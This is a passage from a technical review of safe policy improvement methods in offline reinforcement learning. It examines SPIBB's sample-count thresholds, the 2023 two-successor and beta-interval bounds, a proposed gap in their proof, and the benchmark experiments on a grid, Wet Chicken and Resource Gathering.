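The variant lost its lead in this experiment, and the original did slightly better. When the baseline is reasonably good, a low count suggests that the action is poor, as at the clinic. Laroche and colleagues point out that the variant benefits from this information, which data from a random policy don't contain.

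They also applied the method to a simulated helicopter, whose position and velocity vary continuously, so hardly any state occurs twice. A neural network replaced the table of values, and a pseudo-count replaced the count. The pseudo-count sums the similarity between the current state and each recorded state in which the same action was taken. With 10,000 to 30,000 transitions, average performance was better than the baseline's at N∧ = 1 and above, and the 10%-CVaR was better at N∧ = 8 and above. These thresholds aren't comparable with those on the grid, because a pseudo-count of 8 can come from 80 recorded states that each have a similarity of 0.1. Theorem 2 doesn't cover this version.

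### The gap on the grid

Wienhöft and colleagues solve Theorem 2 for the threshold, leaving out the estimated gain:

N∧ = 32V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

For the grid with ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 32 million samples per pair, four times the 8 million from Theorem 8, because of the unproved factor of 2. But SPIBB needs this many samples only for the pairs it changes.

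The next table shows what the theorem gives on the grid for smaller thresholds. The last column is the ζ that it guarantees before subtracting the estimated gain:

| N∧ | Bound on the L1 error | First term of ζ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.16 | 253 |
| 10 | 2.23 | 179 |
| 20 | 1.58 | 126 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 5.6 |
| 2 million | 0.005 | 0.4 |
| 32 million | 0.00125 | 0.1 |

No policy on the grid can lose more than 0.4, so the first term alone gives no information until N∧ reaches 2 million. At N∧ = 10, it is about 179, in a problem where no return exceeds 1. The bound on the L1 error at that threshold is also above 2, the largest value the error can take, so it places no limit on where the free actions might lead. The theorem therefore does not explain the safety seen in the experiments at N∧ = 5 or 10.

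Subtracting the estimated gain helps only when the threshold is already huge. Suppose the gain is 0.2, the true difference between the baseline and the best policy. The first term can then be as large as 0.3 for the same ζ of 0.1, so 3.5 million samples are enough instead of 32 million. The largest datasets in the grid experiments have 10,000 trajectories, with perhaps a few hundred thousand transitions in total, so SPIBB would have returned the baseline every time with a threshold in the millions.

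The formula can't help a user choose among small thresholds either. Raising N∧ from 10 to 20 lowers the first term by 52, while the estimated gain can't fall by more than 1. A user who minimized ζ would therefore keep raising the threshold until every pair was bootstrapped.

Other methods in the same experiments showed a similar gap. Reward-adjusted MDP, proposed by Petrik and colleagues, reduces an action's reward by a constant divided by the square root of the action's count. Laroche and colleagues put the constant required by the theory at about 100, but the value that worked on the grid was 0.003. At 0.002 the method behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 it produced policies that stayed away from the goal. For the method of Thomas and colleagues, which tests a candidate policy on separate data, the best compromise was δ = 0.9, a test with only 10% confidence. SPIBB was much less sensitive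 to its setting than Reward-adjusted MDP, which is a practical advantage when the right value is unknown.

### Two million samples for a boat on a river

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, examined which thresholds work best and what guarantees come with them. They used random MDPs and Wet Chicken, a problem in which a boat drifts on a river toward a waterfall. The reward increases as the boat gets closer to the edge, but if the boat goes over, it starts again upstream. Wet Chicken has 25 positions and five actions. The optimal policy scores 43.1, a uniformly random policy scores 20.7, and the baseline, a sensible rule with some random actions mixed in, scores just under 30.

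They tried a range of settings for each algorithm and kept the best, with 10,000 runs per algorithm. For SPIBB, the best thresholds were N∧ = 10 on the random MDPs and N∧ = 7 on Wet Chicken. The same group had used these values earlier that year in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2022). The values agree well with Laroche and colleagues' earlier findings.

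In a second test, Scholl and colleagues chose the settings to make the guarantees meaningful. They allowed a loss of 8 with δ = 0.05 and calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 from Theorem 2. They concluded that SPIBB would return the baseline on any reasonable dataset, and left it out of the test. The formula gives about 2.07 million for δ = 0.05 and 1,832,114 for δ = 0.95, so they may have swapped the failure probability with the confidence level, but the difference doesn't affect their conclusion.

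Their estimate of far more than 10 million observations is, if anything, too low. The baseline in this test takes each of its less preferred actions 4% of the time. For one of these actions to reach a count of 2.07 million at a position, the boat has to visit that position about 52 million times, and until then SPIBB can't change the policy there. Even then, the guarantee would be weak, because it would allow a loss of 8 from the baseline's 29.5, and the remaining 21.5 is barely better than acting at random.

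The other algorithms in the test came with guarantees that were easier to satisfy. One was a corrected version of Soft-SPIBB, which limits how far the policy may move instead of using a threshold as SPIBB does. After a million steps, its 1%-CVaR was 32.1, but its guarantee was only 21.5. A sharper inequality, which takes the variance of the returns into account, raised the 1%-CVaR to 35.4 with the same guarantee. Scholl and colleagues chose the settings so that the guarantees should hold in at least 99% of runs. They held in every run, which suggests that the bounds are too loose. The tightest guarantee, 37.6 for a policy with a 1%-CVaR of 38.0, is not strictly proven, because the method behind it approximates the uncertainty and assumes a normal distribution.

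### Choosing a threshold with one dataset

Both groups found their best thresholds by measuring policies in the true environment, which an operator with only one dataset can't do. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) calls a reduced need for tuning crucial in this situation. It introduced Soft-SPIBB, which limits the total estimated error from policy changes in each state. On the helicopter task, Soft-SPIBB was less sensitive to its hyperparameter than SPIBB. Scholl and colleagues later showed that an assumption in Soft-SPIBB's safety proof can fail.

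The easiest choice is to copy a threshold between 5 and 20 from the published experiments. This is reasonable for problems that resemble those experiments, including in how things go wrong. On the grid, a slip adds a few steps. If an action instead causes a disaster 1% of the time, twenty samples will contain no disaster with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the estimated model will then assign the disaster zero probability. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, the operator needs about 300 samples. A suitable threshold therefore depends on the probability of the rarest outcome that matters, and the benchmarks don't provide that probability for a hospital.

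The operator can also treat the estimated model as the real environment, simulate many datasets of the same size from it, run SPIBB on each with several thresholds, and compare the worst runs. This shows whether a threshold is too low for the ordinary noise in the problem, but it can't reveal outcomes missing from the data. The check is weakest for the rarest state-action pairs, since an action seen once in a state always has the same outcome in the simulation. If that outcome was lucky, a threshold that lets the policy exploit it will look better than it should.

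Thomas and colleagues set some of the data aside to test the finished policy, which avoids relying on the estimated model. But they must then estimate how the new policy would perform from runs of the old one. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data this requires can grow exponentially with the horizon.

If a dataset were large enough for Theorem 2 to be useful, the operator could instead compute ζ for several thresholds and keep the best. The chance of failure could then be higher than for a single threshold, because each threshold has its own set of bootstrapped pairs and so its own options. Suppose that in some cell "left" has 8 samples and the other moves have more than 10. With N∧ = 10, an option that reaches this cell may continue to the left, but with N∧ = 5 it always ends there. The two thresholds therefore require estimates of different distributions, which can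 go wrong on different datasets. If the estimates for each of nine thresholds fail with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 0.9, and the threshold with the best result may well be one that failed.

The remedy is to list the thresholds before looking at the data and divide δ among them. The required count grows slowly with the number of thresholds because δ appears only inside the logarithm. With nine thresholds on the grid, each gets δ/9, which adds log 9, or 2.2, to the 24.9 and raises the required count by about 9%. Even allowing every whole number from 1 to a million would raise it by only 55%. An operator can also give larger shares of δ to the thresholds that seem most likely to be useful.

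Strictly speaking, a single threshold has a related problem. The proof applies the Weissman inequality as if the options had been fixed beforehand, but they depend on which pairs are bootstrapped, and so on the counts in the same data that the proof uses to estimate them. The 100 pairs on the grid allow 2¹⁰⁰ different sets of bootstrapped pairs. Dividing δ among all of them would add 69 to the logarithm and nearly quadruple the required count. A proof that bounded the errors of single actions, without options, would avoid both problems, because its bounds would hold whichever threshold the operator chose afterwards.

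## Rewriting transitions as two-way choices, 2023

The term log 2^|S| in Theorem 2 comes from the Weissman inequality, which covers every set of states in which an option might end. With only two possible end states, 2^|S| would shrink to 4. Wienhöft and colleagues tried to get this reduction for every MDP by replacing each many-way transition with a series of two-way ones. From this they derived two new bounds for SPIBB that grow only logarithmically with the number of states. The rewriting is correct, but the proof of the bounds has a gap.

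### One move as three splits

Take the move "up" on the grid again, with its probabilities of 0.75 for the cell above, 0.10 for each side and 0.05 for the cell below. The rewritten MDP leads to the same four cells through two auxiliary states, x₂ and x₃:

| Position | One outcome | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original cell, after choosing "up" | cell above: 0.75 | x₂: 0.25 |
| x₂ | cell to the left: 0.10/0.25 = 0.4 | x₃: 0.6 |
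| x₃ | cell to the right: 0.10/0.15 = 0.667 | cell below: 0.333 |

The agent reaches x₂ only if it did not go up, and x₃ only if it went neither up nor left, so the probabilities in these states are conditional. At x₂, for example, the 0.10 probability of "left" is divided by the 0.25 that remains once "up" is ruled out.

Multiplying along each path gives back the original probabilities. The agent goes left with probability 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, right with 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.667 = 0.10, and down with 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.05. This works for any number of successors, because each conditional probability has the chance of getting that far as its denominator, and the denominators cancel. (The paper's general formula for the last split contains a slip, but the example in its figure has the right values.)

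Each auxiliary state has a single action, τ, so the policy has nothing to decide there. The agent earns no reward in these states, and the discount factor is 1 instead of γ. Suppose again that the cells above and to the right are worth 0.6 and the other two are worth 0.5. Working backwards gives a value of 0.567 for x₃ and 0.54 for x₂. The expected value of the next cell is then 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.54 = 0.585, as in the original MDP. Discounting this once by 0.95 gives 0.556. If the auxiliary steps were also discounted, the result would be 0.546, and the rewritten MDP would undervalue moves that take a long path through the auxiliary states.

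Since every action keeps its value in this way, each policy has the same performance in both MDPs. Wienhöft and colleagues mention that similar constructions already existed for other kinds of decision processes.

### Splitting the counts

The dataset must be rewritten in the same way. Suppose it contains 20 attempts to go up from this cell, of which 15 went up, 1 left, 2 right and 2 down. The first split then has 20 samples, divided 15 to 5. The five attempts that didn't go up provide the samples for x₂, divided 1 to 4, and the four that went right or down provide those for x₃, divided 2 to 2.

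The estimated probability of going down is 5/20 × 4/5 × 2/4 = 0.10, the same as the direct count of 2 in 20 gives. The rewriting therefore changes neither the estimated model's transition probabilities nor any policy's estimated performance. The rewritten dataset has 29 entries for this pair instead of 20, but Wienhöft and colleagues stress that it holds no additional information.

The splits in the dataset use only successors that occur in it. But comparing the estimated model with the true one requires both to use the same splits in the same order, so a successor that never occurred must keep its place with a count of zero. This is easy to do in a proof, where nobody has to know the true successors in advance.

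The rewriting and its auxiliary states appear only in the proof. SPIBB still runs on the original dataset, with the same counts and copying rule, and returns the same policy for a given N∧. The proof would let an operator report a smaller ζ for that policy or choose a lower threshold for the same ζ.

### Theorem 3

For an MDP with at most two successors per action, Wienhöft and colleagues replace 2^|S| in Theorem 2 with 2² = 4. The logarithm becomes log(8|S||A|/δ). For a general MDP, they apply this result to the rewritten version, which has more states. Each state-action pair with k successors needs k − 2 auxiliary states, and k is at most |S|, so the total number of states is at most

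|S| + |S||A|(|S| − 2) ≤ |S|²|A|

Putting |S|²|A| in place of |S| gives Theorem 3, in which the allowed loss is

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · log(8|S|²|A|² / δ) ) − estimated gain

Only the logarithm differs from Theorem 2, where it was log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ). With δ = 0.1, the logarithm falls from 24.9 to 13.6 on the grid, and from about 6,945 to 25.6 in a problem with 10,000 states and four actions. The required count is proportional to this logarithm, so it would fall by a factor of about 1.8 on the grid and about 270 in the larger problem.

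The added states barely increase the number of samples needed because they appear only inside the logarithm. The bound of |S|²|A| states is also somewhat loose. On the grid, it allows 2,500 states with four actions each, or 10,000 state-action pairs. But each auxiliary state has only one action, so there can be at most 2,400 pairs, even if every move could lead to every cell. Counting the pairs exactly would lower the logarithm by another 1.4.

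### Why two successors, and when the old bound is smaller

A split could also have three or more outcomes. Larger splits need fewer auxiliary states, since a split with k outcomes does the work of k − 1 two-way splits, but the Weissman inequality then has more sets of outcomes to cover. In an appendix, Wienhöft and colleagues work out that the quantity inside the logarithm is proportional to 2^k/(k − 1):

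| Outcomes per split (k) | 2^k/(k − 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 114 |

Two-way and three-way splits are equally good. Splitting four ways instead of two adds only 0.3 to the logarithm, and splitting ten ways adds 3.3. Wienhöft and colleagues chose two because a two-way split has a single unknown probability, for which a tighter bound exists.

Comparing the two logarithms shows that Theorem 2 still gives the smaller bound when 2^|S| < 4|S||A|, which requires few states and many actions. With four actions, the condition holds only in MDPs with at most six states. With 25 states, it requires more than 335,000 actions.

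### An interval for one probability

The second bound is based on a direct estimate of the single probability p in each two-way split, instead of the Weissman inequality. The estimate begins with a uniform prior, meaning that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any data are collected. After k₁ samples with one outcome and k₂ with the other, Bayes' rule gives a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. Cutting off an equal share of probability at each end leaves an interval that contains p with the desired probability.

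Suppose that there are 20 samples and the interval has to contain p with probability 90%. If the samples split 10 to 10, it runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, a width of 0.34. If they split 16 to 4, it runs from about 0.62 to 0.90, a width of 0.29. An even split gives the widest interval, so Wienhöft and colleagues use its width for every pair. For n samples and a failure probability of δ_T, the width is

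1 − 2 · I⁻¹(n/2 + 1, n/2 + 1)

Here I⁻¹ is the inverse incomplete beta function and gives the point below which a beta distribution with these parameters has probability δ_T/2. The formula subtracts this value twice because the distribution is symmetric.

With two outcomes, the L1 error is twice the error in p. If the observed frequency lies in the middle of the interval, the L1 error is at most the interval's width. In the example with an even split, this bound is 0.34, while the form of the Weissman inequality used for Theorem 3 gives 0.61.

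When the samples split unevenly between the two outcomes, the observed frequency isn't quite in the middle of the interval. With 16 of 20 samples, the frequency is 0.80 and the lower end of the interval is 0.18 away, which corresponds to an L1 error of 0.37. At the sample counts the guarantees require, the interval is almost symmetric around the frequency, so the difference hardly matters.

Theorem 4 uses this width in place of the Weissman bound, with δ_T = δ/(|S|²|A|²):

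ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · (1 − 2 · I⁻¹(N∧/2 + 1, N∧/2 + 1)) − estimated gain

The theorem as printed lacks the 2 in front of I⁻¹, although the lemma it rests on and the paper's summary table both include it. The 2 is needed because I⁻¹ approaches one half as N∧ grows. Without it, the expression in brackets would never fall below one half, and on the grid, ζ before subtracting the gain would stay above 40 however much data the operator had. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025), which shares Suilen as an author, also includes the 2 when it restates the bound. Its version of the threshold from Theorem 3 has a different misprint, ζ instead of ζ² in the denominator, which makes the requirement ten times too small at ζ = 0.1.

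The gain from the beta interval is smaller at the low failure probabilities that a whole MDP requires. On the grid, with δ = 0.1, each split may fail with probability 0.00001. For large counts, the beta interval then bounds the L1 error by about 4.42/√N∧, which is 15% less than the 5.21/√N∧ in Theorem 3.

No formula gives N∧ directly for a chosen ζ, but a computer can find it quickly. If the estimated gain is left out, since it is unknown before SPIBB runs, an allowed loss of 0.1 on the grid requires a width of at most 0.00125. The width shrinks as the count grows, so the operator can start with a count known to be large enough, such as the one from Theorem 3, and repeatedly halve the range that contains the smallest sufficient count. This takes about 25 steps even if the range covers tens of millions of counts.

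### The prior

The Weissman inequality holds for any true probabilities. The beta interval instead gives the probability that p lies in a certain range, given the data and a prior. If the prior poorly describes the environments where operators use the method, the guarantee may fail with probability greater than δ.

The rewriting also changes the prior. If all distributions over the four neighboring cells are equally plausible at the start, the probability of the first cell averages one quarter, so its prior isn't uniform. Wienhöft and colleagues therefore extend the result to other beta priors. Such a prior acts like extra samples and narrows the widest possible interval, so the uniform prior, which still applies at the last split, gives the largest bound. For an unknown beta prior, they suggest using n/2 instead of n/2 + 1 in the formula, which gives the prior no weight.

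The Clopper-Pearson interval is a standard alternative that needs no prior and contains the true p with at least the stated probability, whatever p is. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) discusses it in a survey of ways to estimate transition probabilities. With 10 successes in 20 samples and 90% confidence, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.40 wide, compared with 0.34 for the beta interval. The difference becomes negligible with thousands of samples, so the prior is a minor weakness that a small change to the theorem could remove.

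### Only the first split has a bound

A more serious problem concerns both theorems. In their appendix, Wienhöft and colleagues apply the options from the proof of Theorem 2 to the rewritten MDP and declare that the action τ in auxiliary states is always bootstrapped.

An option ends only where the policy has a free choice, so no option can end in an auxiliary state. The option that starts with "up" passes through x₂ and x₃ if necessary and reaches one of the four original cells, so it still has at least four possible end states, as it did before the rewriting. But the proof sets the option's end distribution equal to the distribution after a single step, which has only two outcomes, the cell above and x₂. Applying the Weissman inequality to those two outcomes bounds the error of the first split but not the errors at x₂ and x₃.

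In the dataset with 20 attempts, the first split has a frequency of 15/20 = 0.75, which is exactly right, so its L1 error is zero. But the estimated probabilities of the four actual cells are 0.75, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, while the true ones are 0.75, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The L1 error over these cells is 0.10, all of it from the later splits.

The same objection applies to MDPs that already have two successors per action and so need no auxiliary states. An option that continues through several rare actions can still end in many different states. The formula with log(8|S||A|/δ) is therefore unproved even for these MDPs, unless every option ends after one step.

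An implausible consequence also suggests that something is missing. If τ is always bootstrapped, options start only in original states, so there are at most |S||A| of them, as stated in the proof of Theorem 4. The failure probability δ would then need to be divided among only |S||A| distributions, and the auxiliary states would not add to the samples needed. On the grid, the logarithm would fall further, from 13.6 to 9.0. An action with a thousand successors would need no more samples than an action with two, apart from the logarithm of the number of pairs. That can't be right, because the number of samples needed to bound the L1 error grows at least in proportion to the number of outcomes.

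### Bounding the later splits as well

One could instead treat auxiliary states as ordinary states and bound the error of every split, but later splits have fewer samples. In the example, "up" has 20 samples and would be free at N∧ = 20, but x₂ has only 5 samples and x₃ has 4. With 25 equally likely successors, the last split gets on average 8% of the state-action pair's samples, so a pair that just reaches the threshold would have splits far below it.

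Marking these splits as rare doesn't help, because copying the baseline protects against a bad choice between actions, and an auxiliary state has only one action. The policy will pass through the split whatever its count, and the estimated model may be wrong about where it leads.

Later splits add less to the total error because the agent reaches them less often. If the agent reaches a split with probability q, the split has about qN samples, so its error is proportional to 1/√(qN). It adds q times this error to the total, an amount proportional to √(q/N). The bound on the total error is therefore the bound for a single split with N samples multiplied by the sum of √q over all splits.

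With 16 equally likely successors, the chain of splits that Wienhöft and colleagues use gives a factor of 10.9. They note that a balanced tree would also work, with the 16 successors divided into two groups of eight, then four groups of four, and so on. Its splits have reaching probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and there are 1, 2, 4 and 8 of each, so the factor is

1 + 2 × 0.707 + 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.354 = 7.2

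The choice between a chain and a tree matters once every split is taken into account. For k equally likely successors, the factor grows in proportion to k with a chain and to √k with a balanced tree. Wienhöft and colleagues remark instead that the choice doesn't matter, since the number of auxiliary states is the same.

Because the error contains a factor proportional to √k, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k, which the rewriting was meant to avoid. The constants are also worse. With 16 successors and a failure probability of 0.001 for the state-action pair, adding up the splits of the balanced tree gives an L1 error bound almost six times as large as the one from applying the Weissman inequality directly.

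### An error that rewriting cannot reduce

No better way of arranging the splits can solve this, because the rewriting leaves the estimated probabilities unchanged. The L1 error over the original successors is the same number before and after. If an action leads to k successors with equal probability and the dataset has many samples of each, the expected L1 error after N samples is about

√( 2k / (πN) )

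The formula follows from the typical error in one frequency. Each frequency has a standard deviation of about 1/√(kN), and the average absolute error of a normally distributed quantity is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying this average error by k, the number of successors, gives the total. For 25 successors and 1,000 samples, the total is 0.13, within the range of 0.11 to 0.16 from Berend and Kontorovich's inequalities.

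In a larger example, the expected error is well above what the proof of Theorem 3 would allow. Take an MDP with 1,000 states and four actions, in which some action leads to every state with equal probability, and suppose that the dataset has 100,000 samples of that action:

| Quantity | L1 error |
|---|---|
| Bound from the square root in Theorem 3 (δ = 0.1) | 0.020 |
| Expected actual error | 0.080 |
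| Bound from the square root in Theorem 2 (δ = 0.1) | 0.119 |

The actual error varies little between datasets, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0032, so it will almost certainly be about four times the bound from Theorem 3. The bound from Theorem 2 holds and is only about 50% larger than the expected error.

Replacing the observed frequencies with another estimator wouldn't help much either. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) reports that, when the number of outcomes is fixed and the number of samples grows, the observed frequencies have roughly the lowest worst-case L1 error of any estimator.

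### From the L1 error to a false step about performance

A large L1 error needn't cause a large difference between estimated and true performance. However, the proof uses the L1 error to bound this difference for any policy that obeys the copying rule, including policies chosen after looking at the data. For those policies, the L1 error can carry over fully into the performance estimate.

Suppose an action leads to k cells with equal probability. In each cell, the agent can either earn 1 or lose 1, and then the run ends. A more common action also leads to these cells, so the dataset contains plenty of samples of both choices in every cell, and the policy is free to make either one. Now consider a policy that earns 1 in every cell whose frequency in the data was too high and loses 1 in every cell whose frequency was too low. Each frequency error makes this policy look better in the estimated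 model than it really is, so its estimated performance exceeds its true performance by γ times the full L1 error.

Any bound that covers all such policies must be at least this large, so for a fixed γ it must grow at least in proportion to √k. A bound that depends on k only through √(log k) will be too small for large enough k, whatever its constant factor. The proof's step for arbitrary policies is therefore false in general, and tracking the splits more carefully can't repair it.

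At γ = 0.95, the constant in the proof allows a difference of 40 times its bound on the L1 error, because errors might recur at every step, but in this example the error occurs only once. With four actions and δ = 0.1, the example exceeds the allowance only when k is above about 170,000. Examples with recurring errors might exceed it at a smaller k. The false step doesn't show that the theorem gives a wrong number for a small benchmark.

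### Whether the theorems could still be true

SPIBB wouldn't return the policy in this example. It chooses the policy with the highest estimated performance, and that policy earns 1 in every cell. Since all cells are then worth the same, errors in their frequencies don't affect the estimate, which equals the policy's true performance. Theorem 3 holds here even though a step in its proof fails.

The theorem's conclusion concerns only two policies, the baseline and the one that SPIBB returns. The baseline existed before the data, so chance errors in the data can't have influenced it. The returned policy does depend on the data, but it must maximize estimated performance. A proof that uses this restriction might avoid the growth with √k, but it would need a different argument from the one in the appendix, which treats the returned policy like any other.

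For small MDPs, there may be another way to justify a threshold from Theorem 3. If Laroche and colleagues are right that their proof contains an unnecessary factor of 2, removing it has the same effect as dividing the logarithm in Theorem 2 by four. On the grid, 24.9 would become 6.2, well below the 13.6 in Theorem 3, so Theorem 3's threshold would be more than large enough. With four actions and δ = 0.1, it would be large enough for up to 79 states. But this argument depends on an unproved conjecture and doesn't address the separate problem that the options themselves depend on the data. It also can't support logarithmic growth in large MDPs, the claim that made Theorem 3 attractive.

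There seems to be no published erratum, and later work treats the bounds as established. Meggendorfer and colleagues cite the 2023 paper for the advice to rewrite an MDP with fewer successors when using L1 bounds. Engelen and colleagues call the beta-based bound the best currently known. Galesloot and colleagues (2026) cite the paper as one source on how much data a guarantee requires, and they mention no problem with it. Suilen's doctoral thesis, *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2025), devotes several sections to the two-successor bounds, so it is the first place to look for a revised proof.

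The objection doesn't seem to appear in the literature either. It comes from comparing the 2023 appendix with Laroche and colleagues' definition of an option, and it hasn't had the scrutiny a published correction would receive. Until someone settles it, an operator who needs a guarantee for a large MDP shouldn't rely on the smaller logarithm in Theorem 3 or on the beta-based version of it.

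## What the 2023 bounds require in numbers

Wienhöft and colleagues compare the three thresholds for a hypothetical MDP with four actions, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, at an allowed loss of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1. The grid has the same values. The next table applies the published formulas to MDPs of four sizes, leaving out the estimated gain. It takes the two newer formulas at face value, despite the gap in their proof. All figures are millions of samples per state-action pair:

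| States | SPIBB (Theorem 2) | Two-successor (Theorem 3) | Beta (Theorem 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31.9 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| 250 | 234 | 23.3 | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 902 | 26.8 | 21.6 |

The first two thresholds are both 1.28 million times a logarithm, which at 100 states is 78.3 for SPIBB and 16.4 for the two-successor bound. The values in the beta column come from a numerical search using the version of the formula with the 2 in front of I⁻¹.

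Increasing the number of states from 25 to 1,000 multiplies the SPIBB threshold by 28 but raises the two-successor threshold by 54% and the beta threshold by 73%. At ten million states, the two-successor formula would require about 50 million samples per pair, while Theorem 2 would require almost 9 trillion.

Wienhöft and colleagues say the two-successor bound requires ten times fewer samples than SPIBB for MDPs of "around a hundred states". Their formulas give a factor of 4.8 at that size and reach ten only near 250 states. Even the beta bound needs about 180 states for a tenfold saving. The error doesn't affect the growth rates.

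The paper reports that an MDP with 100 states still needs over 10 million samples per state-action pair, and calls this "infeasible in practice". A policy change needs two free actions in the same state, so even one change takes at least 32 million samples with the beta threshold. Freeing all 400 pairs would take at least 6.4 billion transitions, or about 200 years of data at one transition per second.

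In Scholl and colleagues' test on Wet Chicken, which simulates a boat on a river, the two-successor formula lowers the count threshold from 2.07 million to 1.18 million, and the beta formula lowers it to about 870,000. With the beta threshold, the boat would have to visit a position about 22 million times, instead of 52 million, before SPIBB could change the policy there.

### Why the thresholds stay in the millions

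The factor of 1.28 million is 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) in both Theorem 2 and Theorem 3. Rewriting transitions as two-way choices changes only the logarithm, not this factor. The 1/ζ² comes from how quickly frequencies approach the true probabilities, and the V_max²/(1 − γ)² comes from how far errors can add up over the horizon.

On the grid, an allowed loss of 0.1 requires an L1 error below 0.00125, so when a transition has two possible outcomes, each probability has to be accurate to about 0.0006. This would take enough data to distinguish a probability of 0.75 from one of 0.751.

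Even if the operator had only one two-way probability to estimate and could use the whole δ of 0.1 on it, the beta formula would require 1.7 million samples. On the grid, the formula requires 12.5 million, about seven times as many, because it divides δ among 10,000 possible pairs. Counting fewer successors or pairs therefore cannot reduce the requirement below 1.7 million while the rest of the argument stays the same.

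The next table shows the beta threshold for 100 states and four actions at other values of γ and ζ, with V_max fixed at 1:

| Discount factor | ζ = 0.2 | ζ = 0.1 | ζ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 159,000 | 636,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 million | 4.0 million | 15.9 million |
| 0.95 | 4.0 million | 15.9 million | 63.6 million |
| 0.99 | 99 million | 397 million | 1.6 billion |

Even at γ = 0.5, where rewards more than a few steps away hardly count, an allowed loss of 0.1 requires 159,000 samples per pair. At 100 states, the beta bound needs 6.3 times fewer samples than Theorem 2. Tightening ζ from 0.1 to 0.04 would offset that entire reduction, as would raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.98.

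### How the experiments chose their thresholds

Since no realistic dataset could reach these thresholds, Wienhöft and colleagues turned the calculation around for their experiments:

1. They chose a threshold for standard SPIBB by hand, such as 100 on the grid.
2. They computed the allowed loss that Theorem 2 gives for it. On the grid, this is about 56 before subtracting the estimated gain.
3. They looked for the smallest thresholds at which Theorems 3 and 4 give the same allowed loss, which are 55 and 27.
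4. They ran SPIBB with each of the three thresholds.

The three methods labelled in the paper's plots are the same algorithm with different values of N∧. The factor 4V_max/(1 − γ) appears in all three formulas and cancels in the third step, so the ratio between the SPIBB and two-successor thresholds depends only on the two logarithms. On the grid at δ = 0.1, these are 24.9 and 13.6, so the two-successor threshold is 55% of the SPIBB threshold.

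Lowering the threshold N∧ can only raise the estimated gain. Because the formulas subtract this gain, the allowed loss at the lower thresholds is no larger than the one for standard SPIBB.

The experiments covered three environments. The first was the grid, with the same baseline as in Laroche and colleagues' experiments. The second was Wet Chicken, where the baseline chose actions at random but favored those with higher values, which it had learned through Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. The third was Resource Gathering, in which an agent on a five-by-five grid collects gold and gems and carries them home, while enemies on certain squares may attack it. This environment has 376 states because the state also records what the agent is carrying and has collected.

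For each environment, the captions of the paper's plots give three sets of thresholds:

| Environment | SPIBB | Two-successor | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100, 200, 400 | 55, 110, 219 | 27, 67, 146 |
| Wet Chicken | 60, 120, 180 | 34, 67, 101 | 10, 36, 61 |
| Resource Gathering | 600, 800, 1,000 | 43, 57, 71 | 12, 25, 37 |

The published formulas with δ = 0.1 reproduce every two-successor threshold in the table. The saving is much larger in Resource Gathering because the logarithm in Theorem 2 is about 271 there, compared with 19 in Theorem 3. The beta threshold of 27 on the grid matches the formula with a factor of 2 in front of I⁻¹. The printed theorem omits this factor, but that probably didn't affect the experiments.

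### Earlier improvement with less data

Wienhöft and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times for every dataset size and reported the mean performance, the 10%-CVaR and the 1%-CVaR. In all three environments, SPIBB with a lower threshold improved on the baseline and approached the optimal policy with less data. On the grid, SPIBB needed about half as much data to start beating the baseline with the beta threshold as with the standard one.

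A saving of about this size is expected, because the baseline takes each action in each state with a fixed probability. A dataset 55% as large therefore contains, on average, 55% as many samples of every state-action pair, and an action that passes a threshold of 100 in the full dataset would pass a threshold of 55 in the smaller one. The two-successor threshold should therefore need about 55% of the data on the grid. The beta threshold is 27% to 37% of the standard one, so it should need about a third of the data, but it needed half. One possible reason is that a policy change based on 27 samples is more often a mistake than one based on 100, which delays a visible improvement in the average.

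Wienhöft and colleagues note that the ratio between thresholds roughly carried over to whole datasets in all three environments, though theory doesn't guarantee this. A dataset doesn't contain the same number of samples of each state-action pair, and performance depends on when the few most useful actions have enough samples to reach the threshold.

In all three environments, Basic RL's CVaR, which measures performance in its worst runs, fell well below the baseline's performance at several dataset sizes. The paper reports no comparable failures for SPIBB at any of the thresholds in the table. This is evidence that a threshold of a few dozen can prevent most of the damage Basic RL does, and that thresholds in the hundreds delay improvement without an obvious benefit on these tasks.

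An experiment with 1,000 repetitions gives weaker evidence about rare failures than the 100,000 that Laroche and colleagues ran. Its 1%-CVaR is the average of the ten worst runs, whereas theirs averaged the worst 1,000. A failure that occurs once in 2,000 datasets would more likely than not be absent from the results of the smaller experiment.

The Resource Gathering baseline, as described, follows the optimal policy but selects each non-optimal action with probability 0.00001. It would therefore depart from the optimal policy about once in 33,000 steps, which leaves almost nothing to improve. A non-optimal action would also need over a million visits to its state to reach even the lowest threshold of 12. This is hard to reconcile with a visible improvement, so the stated probability may be a misprint, or the actual baseline may have differed in some other way.

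### An allowed loss larger than any possible loss

Every run on the grid satisfied the stated guarantee because violating it was impossible. The three standard thresholds there correspond to allowed losses of about 56, 40 and 28, but the largest possible loss is 0.4, the baseline's entire performance.

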